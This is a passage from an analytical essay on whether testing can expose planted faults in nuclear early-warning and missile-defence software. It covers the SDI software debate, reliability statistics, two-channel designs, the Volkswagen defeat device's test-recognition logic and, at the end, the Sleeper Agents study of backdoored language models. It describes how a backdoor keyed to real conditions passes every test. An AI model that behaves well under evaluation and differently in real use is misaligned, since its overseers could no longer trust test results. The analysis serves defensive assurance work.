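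Frederick Brooks, who wrote a classic book on why large software projects go wrong, disagreed with Parnas. He told a Senate hearing that he saw no reason why existing methods could not produce the kind of software SDI required.

*Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989), which the defence consultant Robert Jarrell wrote for the conservative Heritage Foundation, built on Eastport's idea that engineers could test small, separate programs more easily than one huge one, and that if each part worked, the whole would be much more likely to work. Jarrell cited a 1986 experiment in which SDIO tracked a rocket in space and destroyed it by collision. Programmers had written the experiment's code, about a million lines, in six months, and it worked the first time.

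He also accused the critics of a double standard, since the United States relied on its missiles without ever having launched a full nuclear strike to check them. The point is fair and applies equally to early warning. But a missile on a test range does most of what it would do in war, which is to fly to a fixed place. A defence or warning system has to interpret what an enemy does, which tests cannot reproduce.

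Jarrell proposed testing the software with exhaustive simulations of different attacks and checking their accuracy with physical experiments. He thought the simulations would be realistic for the software because a computer "will not know whether a simulation is real or not" and so must treat each one as a real attack.

### The 1988 finding

The Office of Technology Assessment had looked at the same question for Congress a year earlier, with an advisory panel that included both Parnas and a former chief scientist of SDIO. The office judged that there was a significant probability, "one large enough to take seriously", that the system would fail catastrophically the first, and presumably only, time it was used in a real war.

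The study defined catastrophic failure as a fall in performance to 10% or less of what the designers expected. A defence designed to destroy 10,000 warheads would fail catastrophically if it stopped only 1,000. The study called the 10% figure arbitrary and gave no numerical estimate of the probability of such a failure. Its finding is therefore an informed judgement based on how large and novel software had behaved before.

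SDIO disagreed. Its officials expected adequate testing to be possible and pointed out that the military had deployed other systems without testing them completely, including the Minuteman missile and Aegis, the Navy's ship-defence system. But Aegis is also evidence against their view. In sea trials, crews fired 20 target missiles towards a ship carrying Aegis and found several software errors that all the earlier testing had missed, which cost about $450,000 to fix. Aegis testers could fire real missiles at the system, but SDI could not be tested that way.

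The Office of Technology Assessment accepted that simulation was necessary and would give some confidence, though nobody could measure how much. Engineers usually validate a simulator by comparing its predictions with real events, which they could not do for a nuclear war. The office said that nobody could predict before a war how nuclear explosions would disturb the environment or which countermeasures the enemy would use. It added that real environments often have characteristics that simulators do not reproduce.

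The study was mostly concerned with accidental error. Its software chapter came closest to discussing sabotage in a list of security breaches, which included an opponent replacing a weapon's software with his own. It warned that changing even a few instructions could be disastrous. It connected such breaches mainly with the communication links that operators would use to load new programs into the defence's computers. A footnote described control over physical access to the computers as a further problem that technical means generally could not solve, and set it aside as outside the study's scope. An insider who works on the software legitimately is harder to stop than either kind of intruder, because he does not need to break in.

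The study raised concerns about how little SDIO was spending on security. Roughly $10 million of the approximately $276 million for battle management and computing went to computer security, compared with about $78 million for battle simulations and the technology for running them.

### Can a program tell a simulation from an attack?

Jarrell's claim is partly correct. An ordinary program computes its output from its inputs and stored state. If a simulator gave it exactly the data that a real attack would produce, and its stored state were also the same, it would respond as it would in the real attack, whatever its programmers intended. A planted fault would therefore act during the simulation, and the testers would see the system miss the simulated attack.

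No simulator is guaranteed to reproduce the data from a real attack exactly, because nobody has such data to copy. Simulated data will resemble real data but differ from it in ways that nobody can fully list, so the important question is how the program responds to those differences.

A program without a backdoor contains nothing designed to respond to the differences between a test and a real attack. It is written to find and track missiles, and small differences will usually leave its output about the same. They won't always, because, as Parnas pointed out, a small change in input can cause a large change in what software does. But Jarrell's reasoning works for this kind of program, and it fits the events of November 1979, when NORAD's computers displayed exercise data as a live attack.

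A sabotaged program could contain an instruction triggered by one of the differences between a simulation and a real attack or, if it is a learned model, a trained response to one. It would then pass every simulation that lacked the triggering condition and fail in the attack. The program would need only one reliable difference in its input, not a general understanding of what is real.

So testers can rely on a simulation if it is perfect, or if it is reasonably good and the program has no backdoor. Jarrell implicitly assumed that there was no backdoor. This was reasonable in his dispute with Parnas, which was about mistakes, but a dispute about sabotage is about whether that assumption is true.

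Even if nobody had sabotaged a learned model, Jarrell's claim would not be fully justified, because the model might have accidentally learned to recognise the simulator's attacks rather than attacks in general.

### When the error is planted

Accidental errors occur regardless of what the tests cover, so each simulation that differs from earlier ones has some chance of finding one. Someone who plants an error can put it where the tests do not go, and then only a different kind of simulation could find it.

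A planted fault also undermines use, the remedy Parnas trusted most. Early-warning systems, unlike SDI, are used every day, which exposes ordinary errors. But as the NORAD record showed, daily use does not include an attack, so it would not expose a fault that activates only during one.

Program size also matters less for planted faults than for accidental ones. Much of the dispute was about whether SDI would need a few million lines of code or a hundred million, because longer programs contain more accidental errors. A saboteur needs only one place to plant a fault, and can find one in a short program as easily as in a long one. Jarrell's point that the programs could be small still has some value, because people can read a small program more carefully, though this does not help with a learned model.

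Eastport's decentralised design protects against the accidental failure of one battle group's computer, since the others carry on. But if all the groups run copies of the same program, they share its errors, and a condition present throughout the attack would trigger those errors in every group at once. Brilliant Pebbles, one option at the time, would have put thousands of small interceptors in orbit, each with its own computer. If they all ran one program, a fault planted in it would be in every interceptor. Having separate teams write separate programs protects against this.

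This is possible, but it can cause new failures. The Office of Technology Assessment described the space shuttle's flight computers, four of which ran identical software and compared their answers. A fifth ran a different program as a backup, to protect against an error shared by the other four. On one early launch attempt, the fifth could not synchronise with the others, and NASA had to postpone the flight by a day.

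Verification looks somewhat better against sabotage than it did against accident. Unlike testing, a complete proof covers every input, including the trigger, so a planted exception to "report every missile detected" would make the proof fail. However, McCarthy noted that to use verification, programmers would need the simulated environment as a program that interacts with the one under test. Such a proof covers only the situations that the simulated environment can produce, and neither the proof nor the tests would catch a trigger outside them. A proof that makes no assumptions about the environment would avoid this, but it needs a specification that applies to any input. "Report every missile detected" may be such a specification for the last stage of the chain, but nobody has one for the stage that decides what counts as a missile.

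Parnas's point about unknown targets, however, is partly a problem for the saboteur, who must forecast the attack too. A state that planned to launch the attack itself would know more, because it would choose some of the attack's characteristics. The backdoor argument is therefore more plausible for a saboteur working for the eventual attacker than for anyone else.

Sabotage by the attacker would also weaken the case for relying on software that had never been tested in a real attack. The Office of Technology Assessment accepted that political leaders might decide to trust a defence that had passed all its peacetime tests, since its purpose was deterrence and nobody would need to know whether the software worked if no attack came. That reasoning assumes the enemy is also unsure whether the software works, and the study noted that Soviet planners would have as much trouble judging it as Americans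 would. A state that had planted a fault would be less unsure. It could not test the fault in a real attack either, so it would still be gambling, but it would have a reason, unknown to the defenders, to expect the defence to fail.

Jarrell's claim suggests a precaution. A program can respond only to differences in the data it receives, so engineers could convert real and simulated data into the same sparse format before the model reads them, keeping only what it needs for its task. This would leave fewer details that could trigger a fault in a real attack but not in a simulation, although it might also remove information that helps the model recognise a real attack. The precaution would not help if the triggering condition were part of the attack itself, in data the model needs. The testers would then be protected only if they had simulated that condition, whether or not they had guessed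 that it mattered.

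## The 1993 NASA paper on what testing can prove

Parnas argued that nobody could justify trust in software that had never been through a real attack, but he did not calculate how far testing falls short. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center made that calculation for software whose failure could kill people. They wrote mainly about systems such as aircraft controls, though they also mentioned the arming of nuclear warheads. They considered accidental faults that appear very rarely. A backdoor triggered only by a real attack is a different problem because it might never appear in tests at all.

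### A billion hours

Engineers traditionally allowed such software a chance of failure between one in ten million and one in a billion, for a mission of one to ten hours.

Software does not wear out. A faulty program has its fault from the start, and gives the same wrong answer whenever the same circumstances return. Butler and Finelli therefore put the randomness in the inputs that the outside world sends to the program. Suppose that each input has the same small probability *p* of making the program fail, independently of the others. The probability of at least one failure in *n* inputs is then

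1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If inputs arrive at a steady pace, the program fails at a constant average rate. At one failure per billion hours, testers using one machine would wait about 114,000 years on average to see the first failure.

Butler and Finelli's own example is ten times stricter, with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, 114,000 years with ten copies and 114 years with 10,000. Test budgets rarely allow more than ten copies. If testers stopped at the first failure and set the test to reject a good system only 5% of the time, it would accept a system ten times worse than required more than half the time. Waiting for three failures would cut that to about 2%, but take three times as long.

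These figures assume that *p* stays constant. If it changed during a flight, testers would have to measure it separately for each stage, which would take even longer.

### Fixing bugs and writing spare versions

Programmers repair faults as they find them, so the failure rate should fall during testing. Reliability-growth models use the speed of this fall to predict how reliable the repaired program will be. Butler and Finelli tried the method on published data from six programs. In one of them, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.08% after the sixth. They fitted a line to the logarithms of these rates and extended it. According to this line, the program would be reliable enough after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. Finding the corresponding bug in each of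 the other five programs would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates depend on the line holding far beyond the data.

Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and fail independently, two or more will fail on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, the chance of a failed vote is about one in 100 million per hour. If the failures aren't independent, the hourly chance could be anywhere between zero and about 1%.

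John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if the assumption were true. Other researchers confirmed the result. The usual explanation is that some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle correctly.

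Butler and Finelli show why testers cannot check that a particular set of versions is independent. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that two fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times more often than independence implies. A hundred years of testing would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure.

Spare versions still help. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) cites a reanalysis of the Knight and Leveson data in which three voting versions were on average five to nine times as reliable as one. That improvement is far too small to support a one-in-a-billion claim.

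Having separate teams build three versions may protect better against sabotage than against accidental faults if the saboteur reached only one team, because the other two versions would outvote the planted fault. But three models trained on the same poisoned data could all have the same backdoor, even if separate teams built them.

### What prior belief can add

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, looked at the same limit in terms of belief. A Bayesian tester starts with a prior, a set of beliefs about how often the program fails, and revises it as evidence comes in. Suppose that the tester initially treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After *t* hours without a failure, the probability that the program will run for another *s* hours without one is

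*t* / (*t* + *s*)

A program that has run for a thousand hours without failing has an even chance of lasting a thousand more. After a year without failure, its chance of lasting a billion hours is about 1 in 114,000.

A more confident prior can take the place of testing. In the simplest version of the calculation, the prior acts like a number *b* of failure-free hours already on record, and the probability becomes (*t* + *b*) / (*t* + *b* + *s*). A tester who wants even odds on a billion clean hours after one year of testing would need *b* to be almost a billion, so nearly all the final confidence would come from the prior. A careful development process or a good record with similar products justifies some initial confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that it could justify nearly this much.

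A tester cannot avoid the problem by claiming to have no prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper on events that have not happened yet, notes that supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting advice. It recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative" by putting all available information into the prior. For a backdoor, that information would include who supplied the training data and who had access to the model.

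### From hours to simulated attacks

The billion-hour figure applies to programs that must handle many inputs correctly every second. Early-warning systems also run continuously, but the argument about dormant backdoors concerns one rare task, reporting an attack. Testers can simulate attacks much more often than real ones occur.

Butler and Finelli noticed this exception. In their strict example, testing takes 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second. For a system that receives one input a month and can process each in a tenth of a second, the same assurance takes 16 days of testing. They warned that systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, and that testers must check every answer. Checking is fairly easy with simulated attacks, because the testers know the system should identify each one as an attack. Even if each simulation lasted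 30 minutes, roughly the flight time of an intercontinental missile, one machine could run 3,000 in about two months.

A few thousand tests are feasible, so the number of tests is not the main obstacle. A simple rule shows what that many tests prove about ordinary errors.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails each test with probability *p*, independently. It passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

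(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this approximation, called the rule of three, to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths. It works well when *n* is above 30.

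If an early-warning model reports all 300 simulated attacks in a test, the 95% upper bound on its chance of missing one is about 3/300, or 1%. A model that really missed 1% of attacks would still report all 300 about one time in 20. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 simulated attacks, all of which the model must report.

The bound is a pessimistic limit, not an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that multiplying several such bounds together gives a result more pessimistic than the 5% level implies.

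Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, explain when engineers may use this kind of reasoning. Testers must detect every failure, and the test inputs must follow the same distribution as the inputs in service, "Not merely similar; but identical." They give the example of software that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches on its maintenance mode. Service records normally leave that combination out, because nobody considers maintenance relevant to normal use. If the combination occasionally comes up in a new installation, the software will fail there despite its clean record.

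Daniels and Tudor give a simpler example, a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it started running on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. Based on those 35,040 hours, the rule of three would put its failure rate at no more than about one hour in 11,700. The actual long-run rate is one hour in 1,461, about eight times higher. The estimate is too low because the test period did not include a 29 February.

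Daniels and Tudor think most software violates the assumption of a constant failure probability, and they distrust software failure rates in general. They add that tests would miss a fault whose trigger a malicious actor had chosen, and that such a fault "evades statistical modelling".

### A rare trigger and an absent one

Now let *q* be the chance that any one simulated attack contains the trigger of a backdoor. Assume that a backdoored model always misses the attack when the trigger is present, that testers notice the miss and trace it to the fault, and that the model otherwise performs as well as a clean one. For simplicity, assume that a clean model passes every test. A backdoored model then passes *n* tests with probability

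(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is 0.001 and testers run 3,000 simulated attacks, the chance that the fault never appears is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the chance that it appears at least once is about 95%. This is the rule of three again, since 3/3,000 is 0.001. With only 300 tests, the fault would have about a 26% chance of appearing.

If *q* is zero, the backdoored model passes with probability 1, however many tests there are.

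Suppose that an official initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the model has a backdoor, and it then passes all 3,000 tests. With *q* = 0.001, the probability that a model has a backdoor and passes is 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.0005. The probability that it is clean and passes is 0.99. The official's new probability of a backdoor should be

0.0005 / (0.0005 + 0.99)

which is about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. With *q* = 0 it should be 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99), which is still 1%.

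| Chance that one test contains the trigger (*q*) | Chance that a backdoored model passes 3,000 tests | Probability of a backdoor after a pass, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | less than one in a trillion | practically zero |
| 0.001 | 5% | 0.05% |
| 0.0001 | 74% | 0.74% |
| 0.00001 | 97% | 0.97% |
| 0 | 100% | 1% |

The result depends almost entirely on *nq*, the expected number of tests that contain the trigger. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves a similar general result for AI models. An evaluator who sees only a model's inputs and outputs cannot reliably estimate the model's risk in use if *nq* stays small, even when the total number of tests is large.

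If *q* is small but above zero, more tests eventually solve the problem. If it is zero, only different tests can help.

Failing to find an accidental fault, the kind Butler and Finelli studied, is somewhat reassuring. A fault that affects one input in a million would probably survive 3,000 tests, but if the tests resemble normal use, it would also cause a failure only about once in a million inputs. This reasoning doesn't hold for a backdoor keyed to a real attack, because its trigger can be present in every attack without appearing in any test.

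Testers don't know *q* because they don't know the trigger. Suppose they think there is an even chance that their simulations include the trigger of any backdoor the model might have, with *q* = 0.001, and an even chance that they omit it. After 3,000 clean tests, the official's 1% estimate that the model has a backdoor should fall to about 0.53%. Unlimited clean tests would lower it only to about 0.50%. If the testers were 90% sure that their simulations included the trigger, unlimited clean tests could lower it to about 0.10%. After the first few thousand tests, better evidence that the simulations include the trigger would lower the estimate more than additional tests would.

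The calculation also assumes that testers notice the fault whenever it acts, which could be difficult. In 3,000 tests with *q* = 0.001, the backdoor would act about three times. If even a clean model missed 1% of simulated attacks, contrary to the earlier simplification, it would miss about 30, give or take five or six by chance. Three extra misses would look like chance variation, so testers would have to find the cause of every miss instead of just counting them. A fault that only delayed a warning would be even easier to overlook. If testers recognised the fault only one time in ten when it acted, their chance of finding it in 3,000 tests would fall from 95% to about 26%.

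### Better simulations

Testers can make their simulations more likely to contain the trigger. If *q* is above zero, increasing it tenfold helps as much as running ten times as many tests. Raising *q* from zero matters most, but testers have to do it without knowing what the trigger is.

Ladkin and Littlewood describe an example. A developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS signals. The software had no function that needed location information, and the developer had deliberately tried to avoid any such dependence. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer anyway, and the software soon stopped working as intended. The dependence was accidental, but testing conditions that everyone has good reason to think irrelevant could also expose a planted one.

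For early warning, this means varying even the features of a simulated attack that should not affect the answer. Simulators built by separate teams would help, because one team may include what another leaves out. But nobody could measure how much this increased *q*, and a saboteur who knew the simulators could choose a condition that all of them lacked.

### Evidence that does not need the trigger

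Proof and inspection do not depend on *q*, because neither requires the fault to act. Suppose that inspecting a model's training data and internal numbers finds 90% of backdoors and never flags a clean model. If an inspection found nothing, the official's 1% estimate would fall to about 0.1%, whether *q* was 0.001 or zero. The value of inspection therefore depends on how often it actually finds backdoors in trained models, which was the question behind the TrojAI programme.

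A valid mathematical proof that a program contains no such fault would reduce the probability to zero, if engineers could settle the doubts about specifications raised in the missile-defence dispute.

Butler and Finelli wrote that experiments can compare alternatives to testing, such as formal proof and spare versions, only for software of low or moderate reliability. For the most demanding uses, engineers would have to choose between these methods by extrapolation or by reasoning that does not rely on experiments.

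### A reliable channel and a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, combine testing and proof. They started from the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The main channel runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults, so its designers had to show only that it would fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so an assessor might reasonably believe that it has no design faults.

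Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. The system fails only if A fails and B fails too. If B is perfect, meaning free of any critical fault, it never fails. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The system's chance of failing on a given demand is then at most

*p*ᴀ × *p*ʙ

where *p*ᴀ is the chance that A fails on that demand and *p*ʙ is the chance that B is imperfect. Assessors normally cannot multiply the failure rates of two channels like this, because demands that are hard for one are often hard for the other. But if they know both probabilities, learning that B has a fault somewhere gives them no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand.

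The probabilities are not known exactly, and one mistake can affect both channels. Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C* for common causes, such as a shared sensor or a misunderstood requirement, which makes the total approximately *C* + *p*ᴀ × *p*ʙ. If *C* is one in 100,000, *p*ᴀ is one in 1,000 and *p*ʙ, the chance that B is imperfect, is one in 100, the system fails on at most about two demands in 100,000. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter, repeats the calculation with *p*ʙ at one in 1,000 and gets 1.1 in 100,000. The risk falls by less than half because common causes now account for most of it.

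In early warning, A could be a learned model that interprets sensor data, and B a short fixed program that reports certain raw detections without interpreting them. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance that the model contains a backdoor that silences it in every real attack, and a 0.1% chance that it misses an attack through ordinary error. Alone, the model would have about a 1.1% chance of missing a real attack. Adding B, with a 1% chance of being imperfect and the same *C*, lowers this to about 0.012%. Even if the model certainly had a backdoor, the bound would be about 1%, the chance that B was imperfect. This protection does not require anyone to have tested the model on the trigger.

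The method requires B to be perfect, or very likely to be. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, extend it to a "quasi-perfect" channel, one that may fail extremely rarely. This is sensible for accidental faults, but for sabotage it brings back the original difficulty, because a channel that almost never fails in tests could still fail in every real attack.

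The common-cause term is also harder to justify against sabotage. The calculation above takes it from limits that British nuclear assessors place on claims about accidents. One insider or supplier with access to both channels would be a common cause, and nobody has comparable experience from which to estimate how likely that is. Using separate suppliers and separate sensors for the two channels reduces the risk of a common cause.

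Allowing either channel to raise an alarm makes false alarms more likely, and Littlewood and Rushby include the resulting harm in their analysis. The expected harm from missed demands depends on how often real demands occur, but the harm from false alarms does not. For a reactor, a false alarm mostly means lost electricity, because an unnecessary shutdown leaves the reactor in a safe state. Nuclear warning has no equivalent safe state, because launching on a false alarm would be a catastrophe and ignoring a real attack might be one too. An alarm from either channel should therefore only make people look at the data, as they did about twelve times a day at NORAD in early 1980. They can still require dual phenomenology before treating an attack as confirmed.

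The simple channel also has to be able to reach those people. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The two computers that moved fuel between tanks had developed faults. A separate, simpler unit monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its low-fuel alarm unless both fuel computers had failed, and the system still counted one of them as working. Littlewood and Rushby suggest the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since the fuel computers had access to more sensors. The crew landed in Amsterdam, and the investigators recommended letting the simpler unit trigger the warning in all circumstances.

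## The Volkswagen defeat device

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a documented case of software deliberately designed to behave one way under test and another in use, whereas the NASA paper and the missile-defence dispute were mainly about software that fails by accident. For about seven years the company sold cars in the United States whose engine software ran the pollution controls properly during official emissions tests and cut them back on the road. American law calls such a mechanism a defeat device.

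### How the software recognised a test

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog. To sell a model in the United States, a manufacturer must send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the results of standard NOx tests and obtain a certificate. The test car runs in place on rollers and follows a fixed speed profile. The main American city test lasts about 31 minutes and covers just under 18 kilometres. Regulators publish the conditions so that any laboratory can repeat the test.

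In a plea agreement with the Justice Department, Volkswagen admitted how it exploited this. In 2006 its engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market, and supervisors realised that it could not both meet stricter NOx limits and attract enough buyers. They had the engineers write software that recognised the published tests. The car met the limit by running in "dyno mode" during a test, and otherwise ran in "street mode", with much weaker emissions controls. Some engineers objected that autumn, but a senior supervisor told them to continue and not to get caught.

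Depending on the car, the emissions controls used extra fuel, wore out a soot filter or consumed a urea solution that needed refilling. Engineers at Audi, part of the Volkswagen group, made their larger cars inject less of this solution outside tests, so that the cars could have a smaller tank and keep a large boot.

In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues reverse-engineered the engine software. When a car started under fairly normal conditions, the software treated the drive as a test until something ruled one out. Its main check compared the distance covered so far with the distance a car would have covered by then in each official test programmed into it. Once the distance no longer matched any of those tests, the software switched to its road settings. Some later versions also checked whether anyone was turning the steering wheel, since a car on rollers doesn't need steering.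 These checks used ordinary signals (time, distance, temperature and steering angle), so the car needed no special sensor to detect the laboratory.

Contag and colleagues point out that this kind of detector can be crude if all its errors are on the safe side. Mistaking a road trip for a test only makes the exhaust cleaner for a while, but mistaking a test for a road trip may expose the manufacturer. General Motors had used a much simpler detector in its Cadillacs in the early 1990s. Testers at the time kept the air conditioning off, so the detector treated air conditioning as a sign that no test was under way.

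In 2012 parts began to fail in some Volkswagens on American roads. The company's engineers suspected that the cars were making the safe error, staying in dyno mode during normal driving, and that this strained the exhaust system. They changed the software to start the car in street mode and switch to dyno mode when it recognised a test, using the steering-wheel check to make recognition more reliable. Volkswagen put the change into existing cars through software updates and told regulators and customers that the updates would improve durability and emissions.

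The Volkswagen case supports premise 2, that a fault's trigger could be something only a real attack produces, because it shows that a program can use its existing inputs to tell a staged situation from a real one. It also shows how hard this can be. Volkswagen had the exact specification of the test and could run it as often as it liked. Yet if its engineers' diagnosis was right, the software misclassified many road trips for years, and the company learned of the problem only because customers' cars broke down. Someone who planted a fault keyed to a nuclear attack would have no specification of the attack and no such feedback.

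### The road study

The discovery began with the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group. European researchers had found that diesel cars on the road emitted on average four to seven times the NOx limit, so the ICCT hired a team at West Virginia University to find out how diesels sold in America performed. The team proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

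*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes tests of three cars, two rented and one borrowed from a private owner. The researchers checked all three for fault codes, then measured their exhaust with portable instruments on board. They drove the cars on up to five Californian routes: a motorway, a mountain road, and city streets in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. They also drove one car for nearly 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle. Two of the cars went through the official tests at the laboratory of the state regulator, the California Air Resources Board.

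The limit was 0.043 grams of NOx per kilometre.

| Car | NOx control | Official city test | On the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trap that stores NOx | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | Urea solution | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Urea solution | Not part of the laboratory tests | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road |

The report did not name the makes, but West Virginia University's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two cars with high readings, A and B, as Volkswagens. Car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory.

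Instrument error did not explain the difference between the road and laboratory results. When car B was tested on the rollers, the portable and laboratory equipment agreed on its NOx emissions to within about 20%. The road runs also had an advantage over the official test, because they began with a warm engine, while the official test includes a cold start, when emissions are usually highest.

One city route followed, with small changes, the Los Angeles streets on which engineers had modelled the official test. Each Volkswagen still exceeded the limit there by at least the lowest factor in its range. The software detected one exact profile of speed over time, which driving the same streets in real traffic did not reproduce.

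Thompson and colleagues took the clean laboratory results as further confirmation that both cars were working as intended, and did not accuse anyone of cheating. They suggested that car B might have too small a catalyst or might be saving urea solution. They had reason to be careful, because a high reading on one route can have an innocent cause, as car C's did on the mountain road. Car B also met the limit on flat stretches of the long trip, with cruise control set to 120 kilometres an hour, although its average for the trip was six times the limit. Three cars were too few to support conclusions about diesels in general.

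### From a discrepancy to an admission

The California Air Resources Board, working with the EPA, tested cars itself and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. According to the Justice Department's January 2017 announcement, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, Volkswagen employees replied for over 18 months with data and presentations suggesting innocent mechanical problems. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that in September 2015, after the agencies demanded an explanation, the company admitted to a second set of engine settings meant to run only during certification tests.

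The EPA issued its first notice of violation on 18 September 2015, for cars with 2.0-litre engines. Volkswagen had sold about 482,000 of these since 2008, according to Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing*. A second notice in November covered some 3.0-litre models, and Volkswagen then told the agency that all its American 3.0-litre diesels since 2009 had a defeat device. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the final count at about 590,000 cars of model years 2009 to 2016. The 2.0-litre cars emitted up to 40 times the NOx limit and the 3.0-litre cars up to nine times.

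The first notice came about seven years after the first sales and nine after the design work. The cheating lasted that long largely because drivers could not see the excess NOx and American rules did not require anyone to check such cars' emissions on the road.

### Hiding during tests and hiding until the attack

The Volkswagen software behaved well in one narrow set of circumstances and badly in nearly all others. A system with a fault keyed to a real nuclear attack would behave badly only during such an attack. The table compares the two, leaving aside ordinary errors.

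| Situation | Volkswagen software | Fault keyed to a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Usual tests | Works properly | Works properly |
| An unfamiliar test | Usually misbehaves | Works properly unless the test contains the trigger |
| Ordinary service | Misbehaves | Works properly |
| Real attack | No equivalent | Misbehaves |

A car maker that cheats this way can be caught by a test it has not anticipated. Before the scandal, according to Thompson and colleagues, a European Commission working group was considering randomly generated speed profiles for laboratory tests, as well as measurements on the road. A random profile would probably have exposed the early Volkswagen software in the laboratory, because a drive that matched no known test would have switched the car to its road settings. The later versions would have been harder to catch, because some of their profiles were loose enough to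 fit many different tests and relied on the steering wheel to rule out real driving.

Surprise tests alone do not expose a fault keyed to an attack, because the system works normally until the attack comes. Ordinary service does not expose it either. Any reasonably long drive with the right instruments was likely to expose the Volkswagens, but years of peacetime warning duty are tests with a *q* of zero, in the terms of the NASA section. A fault keyed to something that conventional missile wars also produce would be an exception, because those wars could trigger it.

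The difference arises because Volkswagen profited from weaker emissions controls only while customers were driving. Its software therefore had to weaken them every day, in hundreds of thousands of cars that anyone could rent. A saboteur who wants to hide an attack needs the fault to act only once.

The steering-wheel check is good evidence for the weak reading of premise 3, that the simulations testers happen to run lack the trigger. Testers had no reason to turn the wheel, since steering seems irrelevant to measuring exhaust, so the software could recognise a test by the unturned wheel. The GPS jammer in Ladkin and Littlewood's example varied the same kind of condition. The Volkswagen case does not support the strong reading, because regulators could have driven a car on the road whenever they chose.

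### What the makers knew

Volkswagen controlled the software, knew the exact test procedure and ran certification tests itself. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch, which supplied the engine computer, wrote the code and that Volkswagen switched it on by setting its parameters. The engineering firm IAV worked with Volkswagen to design and test the software, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Volkswagen*. An outside attacker would have much less access than any of these companies. How much a state could learn about an enemy's systems is a question for the wargame.

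Contag and colleagues, however, had design documents that car enthusiasts were trading online, which included a diagram of the test-recognition logic under the misleading name "acoustic condition". They built a tool that searched engine software for the same logic. It successfully analysed 924 versions, taking under two minutes each on average, and flagged a potential defeat device in 406. This counts against premise 4, that only the trigger reveals the fault, at least for handwritten code. But the tool could find only designs like Volkswagen's, and was not built to find the timer-based device that the same researchers identified in a Fiat. A learned model also contains no block of logic for such a tool to look for. The ICCT's *VW defeat devices* describes outside evaluation as difficult because complicated code conceals the devices, and recommends a seven-step method based on testing the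 vehicle.

The closest counterpart to Volkswagen in early warning may be a contractor rather than a saboteur. To pass an acceptance test, a company could tune its model to the simulated attacks in that test. Like Volkswagen, it would need to know only the test, and would not have to forecast a real attack. Daily service would reveal whether the model handled ordinary launches badly, as road testing revealed the cars' excess emissions, but not whether it handled other mass attacks badly. Testing the model on new simulations that the contractor had never seen would be a good defence, since a model tuned in this way would do worse on them.

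## The Sleeper Agents experiment

Language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, can also be given hidden conditions like the one Volkswagen's engineers wrote into their code. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs That Persist Through Safety Training*. They trained language models to behave well until a trigger appeared, then tried to remove the bad behaviour with the methods developers normally use to make such models safe. The bad behaviour mostly survived.

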